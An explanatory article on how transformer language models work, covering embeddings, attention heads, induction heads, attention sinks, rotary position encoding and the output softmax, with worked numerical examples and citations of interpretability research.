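# How transformers turn internal vectors into words: attention, the residual stream and the output layer

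## Tokens, vectors and the parts of a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary. A program picks one item, adds it to the passage, and runs the same computation again. Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which each layer of the network modifies in turn. The last list determines the probabilities for the next item. The earlier lists hold intermediate results, and researchers have done a good deal of work since 2020 to find out what those lists contain.

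Text enters in pieces known as tokens. A tokenizer, which is a separate program, cuts the text into whole words, parts of words and symbols from a vocabulary of V items, and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The number is only an address. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives the example of token 7193, which is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. So the network's first step is to look up, for each token, a learned vector of d numbers, the token's embedding. The embeddings of the whole vocabulary form the columns of a matrix, $W_E$. (Some authors write them as rows, which changes nothing but the notation.)

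A vector is an ordered list of numbers that can be thought of as an arrow with a length and a direction. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing the dot product by both lengths, here 5 and 5, gives the cosine similarity, 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The arithmetic is the same in 2,880 dimensions as in two.

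The dot product also measures how much of a vector lies along a chosen direction. If $u$ has length 1, then $u \cdot h$ is the coordinate of $h$ along $u$. This is what researchers mean when they call a property a direction. Svozil describes a simplified gender axis, an arrow from the average vector of feminine-marked words to the average vector of masculine-marked words. A new vector's coordinate along that arrow, measured from a baseline, shows which side of the contrast it falls on and how far out it is.

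### Word vectors before transformers

The idea that useful directions can come out of plain text, without anybody labelling anything, became popular with word2vec. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two very simple networks. One predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Skip-gram has two vectors for each word, $v$ for its role as the middle word and $v'$ for its role as a neighbour, and the probability of finding neighbour $o$ near middle word $c$ is

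$$p(o \mid c) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_c)}{\sum_{w} \exp(v'_w \cdot v_c)}.$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. This formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training gradually changes the vectors so that words that occur nearby get higher probabilities. "Coffee" and "tea" have many neighbours in common, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions. Computing the full sum at every step is slow when the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of words. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) therefore replaced it with negative sampling, an easier task in which the network only has to tell a true neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words.

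Word2vec became famous for arithmetic on word vectors. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 semantic questions like this (capitals, currencies, family words) and 10,675 grammatical ones (plurals, past tenses), and counted an answer as right only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. Their best model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on six billion words of news text, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly.

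Mikolov and colleagues also tried adding word vectors, and found "Volga River" among the words nearest to the sum of "Russian" and "river". They explained that the vectors feed into an exponential, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies their probability distributions over neighbouring words. The product is high only where both distributions are high, so the sum behaves like a logical AND. Transformers also build their vectors by addition.

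The king-and-queen result is much weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the search for the nearest word leaves out the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) put them back in, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was one of the three 98% of the time. In 93% of cases it was the word to which the calculation had added the difference, which for king − man + woman would be "king". Linzen also tested ignoring the difference and returning that word's nearest neighbour. This got 70% of plurals right, presumably because "bananas" is already close to "banana". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concluded that nobody should use the standard test to measure such regularities.

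Still, the differences between word vectors did carry information. In one of Linzen's word2vec spaces, the usual method scored 0.60 overall, 0.36 above the version that ignored the difference. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern to the statistics of text. It models a table that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, and derives the analogy structure from that model. The theory also accounts for the odd earlier observation that an analogy survives when every word pair that exemplifies it is deleted from the corpus. "King" and "queen" don't need to appear together, as long as they occur with other words in systematically different ways. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) follows how such parallel directions form during training and from layer to layer, which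 the theories of word2vec leave out.

A more serious limit for anyone who wants to process sentences is that word2vec has one vector per word. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river, and both have to share. Under a model of text that Svozil takes from earlier work by Arora and collaborators, the shared vector is approximately an average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, weighted by how common each sense is:

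$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx p_{\text{finance}}\, v_{\text{bank, finance}} + p_{\text{river}}\, v_{\text{bank, river}} + \dots$$

If nine in ten uses of "bank" are financial, the word's average vector lies close to the financial sense, and you can't tell from it that a particular sentence was about a river. The averaging also distorts the vectors of other words. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) gives the example of "mouse", whose single vector pulls those for "computer" and "rabbit" towards each other. Some systems stored several vectors per word, but then had to choose among them in each sentence. A transformer instead starts every occurrence of "bank" from the same vector, then changes that vector according to the text before that occurrence.

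### One prompt through a transformer

If each word is one token, a plausible next token after "The river bank was" is "muddy". After "The central bank was", it might be "raising". Both prompts end in the same token, "was", so the information that makes the two predictions differ has to reach the last position from earlier ones.

Most current text generators are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network looks up four embeddings, one per token. It also needs information about order, since "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same tokens. Some models add a position vector to each embedding. Many newer ones instead encode position during attention, by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

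From here on the network maintains one vector at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this name standard in interpretability research, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to the stream. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A layer in the most common arrangement computes

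$$m_i = h_i + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_1), \dots, \text{Norm}(h_i)),$$
$$h_i^{\text{new}} = m_i + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(m_i)).$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the current position and earlier ones. The weights come from dot products between projections called queries and keys. In the example, attention can copy information about "river" into the vector at "bank". In a later layer, it can copy information about the river bank into the vector at "was".

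The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. In its simplest form it is $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$. The first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, expands the vector to a larger size, often 4d (*Formulation*, course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024). A non-linear function $g$ then acts on each entry, and the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, brings the result back to d numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each of the expanded entries, or neurons, as taking a dot product of the incoming vector with a stored pattern. The better the match, the more of that neuron's output vector goes into the stream.

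Normalisation controls the size of the numbers in a vector. The version in many current models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean. The equations above normalise only the copy of the stream that goes into each part, so the stream itself keeps its unnormalised values. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes that the open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 instead normalise after each part. This difference matters when applying a method from one model family to another.

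The model applies one more normalisation after the last layer. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the vector at the final position, here "was", into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, again by dot products. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Skip-gram used its second set of vectors in a similar way. The program picks a token, say "muddy", appends it to the text, and continues the computation with five tokens. The network's weights do not change throughout this loop.

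According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open models has a residual stream of d = 2,880 numbers, 36 layers, 64 attention heads per layer (counting query heads) and a vocabulary of V = 201,088 tokens. $W_E$ and $W_U$ therefore each hold 201,088 × 2,880 numbers, or about 580 million, which agrees with OpenAI's combined figure of 1.16 billion. Together they make up about 1% of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the MLPs, because each layer has 128 alternative MLPs ("experts"), with a small router that sends each token through four of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test new methods, has d = 768, 12 layers and V = 50,257, according to *VASAE* (2026), one of the studies that use it.

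Some models reuse the embedding matrix as $W_U$. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters as doing this, and the 8-billion-parameter version as having separate matrices. When the matrices are separate, a token's direction at the input may differ from its direction at the output.

Every part adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the parts so far. In gpt-oss-120b, the vector at "was" after the last layer is the sum of 73 vectors: one embedding, 36 attention outputs and 36 MLP outputs. These vectors are not independent, because each part's output depends on what earlier parts added.

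Only the attention part of the first layer receives bare token embeddings (together with position information, in models that add it there). By the time the first MLP runs, attention has mixed in earlier tokens, so the MLP and every later layer receive vectors that combine a token with its context. Elhage and colleagues show why this matters by describing a transformer with no layers. Its scores are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would give "The river bank was" and "The central bank was" identical continuations, since both end in "was". They also avoid the word "embedding" for vectors in the middle of the network, though many papers use it, partly because those vectors often hold information about tokens at other positions.

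In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with context in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the last two of which are transformers. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variation among that word's vectors in different sentences. Vectors of the same word also grew less alike from lower layers to higher ones. Raw cosine similarity would have hidden much of this, because in GPT-2's last layer the vectors of almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 means little where random pairs score 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted the score of random pairs first.

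Context seems to add much more to a word's vector than a choice between a few stored senses. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) plotted BERT's vectors for a word in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and generally found clear clusters by sense, but the clusters had finer structure inside them. Ethayarajh also found some of the largest variation in words like "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have separate senses. These models are small by current standards, and the exact percentages may well not carry over to newer ones.

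### Readings and interventions

Researchers have two kinds of evidence about what a vector in the stream contains and what it does.

A reading extracts information from a vector without changing it. The most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on vectors whose correct labels they already know. To test whether the vector at "bank" distinguishes rivers from finance, researchers would collect vectors from many labelled sentences, fit a direction $u$ and a threshold, and check the accuracy on sentences not used in training. A lens is a reading that turns a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Both show that information is present in a form the method can extract. As Svozil points out, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the direction the probe found. The information may be present without any later layer responding to it.

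Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, which means changing something and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes a part, such as by setting the output of one attention head to zero or to its average. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same idea at the input, where one deletes a token and measures how much the probability of the predicted word changes. Patching swaps in a part from another run. One could save the vector at "bank" from "The central bank was", put it in the same place while the model processes "The river bank was", and check whether the probability of "muddy" falls and that of "raising" rises. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $u$ to the residual stream vector $h$, giving $h + \alpha u$. It is the natural follow-up to a probe because it can test the direction that the probe found.

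Interventions can also mislead, mostly when they have no effect. If a prompt mentions the river twice, deleting one mention may not change the prediction, even though the model would have relied on either mention if it were the only one.

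## How attention combines vectors (from 2017)

Before the transformer, translation systems in the mid-2010s used attention alongside recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Attention let these systems retrieve information about particular words that the summary might have lost. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network and kept attention. This made training much faster, because a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, while attention can process every position of a training text at once. It also let information move from any position to any other in one step, however many words lie between them.

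### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the normalised copy of the residual stream at position $i$, which is what the attention part of a layer usually receives. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax:

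$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

Researchers say that position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large. Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum back into a vector of d numbers that the head adds to the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i.$$

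Here is the calculation for one head at "bank" in "The river bank was", with made-up numbers and $d_k = 4$. The query at "bank" is (2, 0, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| river | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |

"Was" comes after "bank", so it gets no weight. In practice, programs compute the scores for all pairs of positions and then set the scores for later positions to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. Without this step, called the causal mask, a model in training could copy the next token from the text instead of learning to predict it.

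Suppose the values are (1, 0) for "The", (0, 2) for "river" and (1, 1) for "bank". The weighted sum, computed from the unrounded weights, is about (0.16, 1.80). Because each value has two entries, $W_O$ has two columns. Each column is a direction in the residual stream, so the head adds 0.16 times the first direction and 1.80 times the second to the vector at "bank". If later layers use the second direction to detect that the text is about water, the head has moved that information from "river" to "bank".

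Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its typical size is about $\sqrt{d_k}$. That is 8 for vectors with 64 entries, the number used in the 2017 paper, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when the weights are this uneven, the softmax's gradients are too small to learn from. In the example, the unscaled scores 0, 6 and 2 would have given "river" a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.84.

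Each head produces one set of weights at each position, so it can read from two places only by averaging them. The first transformer therefore had eight heads in each attention part, with 64 numbers per head and a residual stream of 512. Attention takes more computation as the number of comparisons grows. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 dot products per head, and a text of 2,000 tokens needs about four times as many. The mask saves some work during generation because it stops later tokens from changing anything at earlier positions, so a program can cache the old keys and values and compute only the new ones.

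### Position as rotation

These formulas don't depend on how far apart two tokens are. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each embedding to mark its position, and found that learned position vectors worked almost equally well. In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to the stream. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers for text, images and 3D data.

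The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $m$, it turns the arrow by the angle $m\theta$. If $R_m$ is the matrix that does this, the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key is

$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k),$$

which contains the distance between the positions but neither position by itself. Say a query pair and a key pair are both (1, 0), and θ is 30 degrees. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the arrows have turned by 150 and 90 degrees, so they are 60 degrees apart and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is 0.5 again. At a distance of three positions it is 0, and at six it is −1. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, the rotation changes no vector's length.

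After twelve positions this pair is back where it started, so it can't distinguish a distance of 2 from a distance of 14. The method therefore turns each pair at a different speed. Fast pairs separate neighbouring positions, and slow pairs change little over a long stretch of text. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, as a result, the entries of a query or key respond to distance on several scales, and argues that fine-tuning should treat them differently. A head can combine pairs that respond to distance with pairs that match content to favour, for example, a nearby noun over a distant one.

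### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In the example, 84% of the weight went to "river", but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a high weight usually doesn't justify concluding that the model used a word. They found that attention weights often don't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. They also found that very different weights could produce the same prediction, by shuffling the attention weights in trained classifiers and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged.

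Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but disputed the one about alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without a model that would compute them. A film review in their data has 179 tokens on average, so they had about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady, and it would be surprising if they couldn't find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

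In their own experiments, they first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On a dataset that separates world news from business news, setting all attention weights equal reduced the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention made so little difference on this task that the task can't reveal much about it. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706.

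Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes data, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original classifier's weights. So the original weights carried information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the simple network, the new weights mostly did badly (0.503 for diabetes), but on a dataset about anaemia they did as well as the originals.

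I would be wrong to treat either result as settling the matter for transformers.

Both groups studied a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, whereas a transformer has many layers, each with many heads. In both designs, the vector at a position contains information about other words, so weight on the position of "bank" isn't the same as weight on the word "bank". *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a more practical test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the classifier changed its decision. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient worked better than using weight alone.

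The weights also don't take the value vectors into account. Suppose the value for "river" in the worked example were (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 2). "River" would still get 84% of the weight, but its contribution would have a length of 0.08, while the contribution from "bank", with 11% of the weight, would have a length of 0.16. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the vector that each position contributes, $a_{ij} W_O v_j$.

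Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token, a marker that divides two passages, but an earlier study had found that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. The reason is that the vectors heads read from the separator are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (the rank correlation was −0.69). This supports the idea that attention to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

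The length of a contribution isn't enough to determine its effect on the output either. Two long contributions in opposite directions cancel, and a long contribution has no effect if it lies along a direction that no later part of the model uses. To find out what a head does, one has to know what information it copies as well as which positions it attends to.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

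Elhage and colleagues made this separation explicit by rewriting the formulas. The usual description of attention joins the results of all heads, $r^1, r^2, \dots$, into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

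So the heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own vector to the stream. (The same additivity makes it possible to split the model's final output into contributions from its parts.)

The four matrices of a head also occur only in two products. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

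The QK product, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head reads, and the OV product, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from there. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors that the head reads, which makes it much easier to analyse. Rotary encoding inserts a rotation between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$, so the QK product is different for each distance between tokens.

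Both products have low rank. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream had 768 numbers and each head had 64. Each product is then a 768 × 768 table, but everything has to pass through 64 numbers. A head's keys and values therefore each depend on at most 64 of the stream's 768 independent directions. The head can read only a small part of a vector, and a different head can read a different part of the same vector without interfering.

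In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, multiplying the two products by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two token-by-token tables. One contains the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the other contains the effect of reading a token on the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. In one such model, 10 of 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that reading a token raised the probability of that same token.

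The tables also explain why a head can make some wrong phrases more likely. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK product makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word attends to it, so the OV product raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in each case. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

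### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Sally". In its simplest form, an induction head works in three steps.

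1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at "Sally" attends to the position just before it and writes into the stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key at "Sally" that includes this information. Its query at the second "Aunt" matches keys that mark a preceding "Aunt", so most of the weight goes to "Sally".
3. The head's OV product copies "Sally" into the stream at the second "Aunt", in a form that raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

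Elhage and colleagues call the link between the first two steps K-composition, because an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's keys. A one-layer model can't do this because its keys contain only the token itself and perhaps its position. It can at most copy a word that often follows "Aunt" in general.

The evidence in small models is good. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. They also examined the weights. If the account is right, the QK product, combined with the previous-token head, should favour identical tokens, and the OV product should raise the score of the token the head reads. All the induction heads scored near the extreme on a measure of both properties. A bug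 in their software made one diagram too simple, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Induction heads also show that attention weights can be both informative and misleading. The weight on "Sally" correctly identifies the source of the prediction, but it doesn't reveal that the match depended on another head in the layer below.

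Elhage and colleagues reported that large models contain many induction heads, built from previous-token heads in the same way. But when researchers examined what the queries and keys in these models were matching, the results were less tidy.

### Features behind attention scores

A feature, in this context, is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the stream. The attention score is linear in the query's vector and linear in the key's vector, so if both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the vector at the second "Aunt" is $2f + g$, where $f$ stands for the word "Aunt" and $g$ for a sad mood, and the vector at "Sally" is $3u + w$, where $u$ stands for "the previous word was Aunt" and $w$ for "first name". Writing $M$ for the QK product, the score before scaling is

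$$6\, f^{\top} M u + 2\, f^{\top} M w + 3\, g^{\top} M u + g^{\top} M w.$$

If $f^{\top} M u$ is 0.5 and the other three products are close to 0, the score is about 3, and nearly all of it comes from the match on "Aunt".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They got the features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally".

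Haiku used both stages of the induction mechanism, but the matches were broader than in the small models. At "Sally", the heads that read from the first "Aunt" responded mainly to a first name following a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", the heads that read from "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. On a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku also used the classic match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", alongside the match on aunts.

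The intervention required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers compensate. When they held the other heads' attention weights fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow using heads that score the colour and the object as a pair, apparently without first working out what colour a banana is. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again apparently without computing the sum first.

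The number of pairs makes this approach difficult. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, 2,500 pairs can contribute to one score. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that most pairs contribute little, which would make the sums manageable. (A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but can learn features for several layers together.) But *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes cases in GPT-2 small where the outcome depends on a balance of positive and negative pairs that no short rule captures. It also questions whether a sparse autoencoder's features are the best units for describing attention, since the autoencoder isn't trained to explain attention scores.

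Other methods find the units differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) needs no trained dictionary and looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align. In large language models, it found such groups for categories of meaning and for binding, the record of which items in a text belong together. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for the low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model write into the stream and that cause a head to attend where it does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices themselves into components and keeps the rotation for distance in the formula. Keeping the rotation is useful because Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis of induction. If a text mentions several aunts,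 a head that matches only names cannot favour the most recent one.

These sums explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the competing scores. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.84 when the competing scores are 0 and 1, but only 0.12 when they are 0 and 5. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this and have to look for important competitors by hand. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) avoids the problem by deleting a feature from the queries or the keys, recomputing the attention weights, and measuring how much they change.

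### Attention sinks

The softmax also makes the weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to the head. If three tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of one third, and the head copies an average of their values. A head can avoid this by giving a high score to a token whose value is close to zero. If the first of the three tokens has such a value and scores 5 while the others score 0, it gets 98.7% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. BERT's separator token seems to serve this purpose, and induction heads attend to the first token when they find no match.

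Researchers call a token that collects weight in this way an attention sink. In most transformers that generate text, it is the first token, often a marker that only signals where the text begins. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention across layers, and 83% in one layer. It also reports that Xiao and colleagues, who coined the name, found that deleting the first few tokens from the cache to save memory makes a model's output collapse. This would make sense if heads put their weight on those tokens when they have nothing to add. Without the sink, that weight has to go to tokens with real content, so heads that should be inactive start adding to the stream.

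The causal mask probably explains why the first token takes this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can read from the first token, while the first token can read only from itself. If all texts begin with the same marker, its vector in each layer is the same for every text, so heads can easily learn a key that always works. The paper also describes Barbero and colleagues' idea that sinks are useful because they help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Attention averages vectors, so many layers of it could make them too similar, and heads that send most of their weight to a sink slow this down.

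Sinks may not be entirely empty, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries structured, global information that affects the output. In those models, some sinks fall on image patches, which can hold information from other patches. In a text model, the first token can't contain any information about the text that follows it, so it could provide at most a constant.

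Some developers have given heads another way to do nothing. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head has a learned number that enters the softmax as an extra score with no token or value behind it, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the company MiniMax tried this, the extra score absorbed most of the unused weight in some heads, but other heads still put it on the first token. MiniMax left the extra score out of its final design.

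## How the last vector becomes a choice of token (from 2018)

Each token's logit is the dot product of the final normalised vector with that token's row of $W_U$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the normalised vector is $h = (2, 1)$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
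|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.41 | 0.88 |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.12 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same number, which cancels in the division. The relative probability of Paris and Lyon therefore depends on one dot product, $h \cdot (w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Lyon}}) = (2, 1) \cdot (1, 0) = 2$, which makes Paris $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as Lyon. The second coordinate of $h$ doesn't affect this comparison, because both rows have a 1 there.

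A separate program then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Before the softmax, it usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits in the example become 10, 6 and −4, and Paris has a probability of 0.98. At a temperature of 2, they become 2.5, 1.5 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The tokens stay in the same order of probability. Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, because a large vocabulary has so many of them. If 200,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in two million, a program would draw one of them 10% of the time.

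The final normalisation removes the vector's length. Residual-stream vectors of (2, 1) and (20, 10) give the same logits, because they differ only in length. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the normalised vectors as points on a sphere, which the output layer maps to an ellipsoid of possible logits. So to become more confident, a model has to change the direction of its final vector rather than its length.

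### Tied and untied embeddings

Like skip-gram, a transformer can have two vectors for each token, a column of $W_E$ for representing it as input and a row of $W_U$ for predicting it. Weight tying uses one vector for both, so that $W_U = W_E^{\top}$. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trace the practice to two papers from 2017, which found that it improved recurrent language models while saving parameters. GPT-2 and BERT adopted weight tying.

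The saving matters most in small models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the embedding matrices make up 73% of the parameters, compared with about 1% in gpt-oss-120b. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as families that tie their embedding matrices, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 as models that don't.

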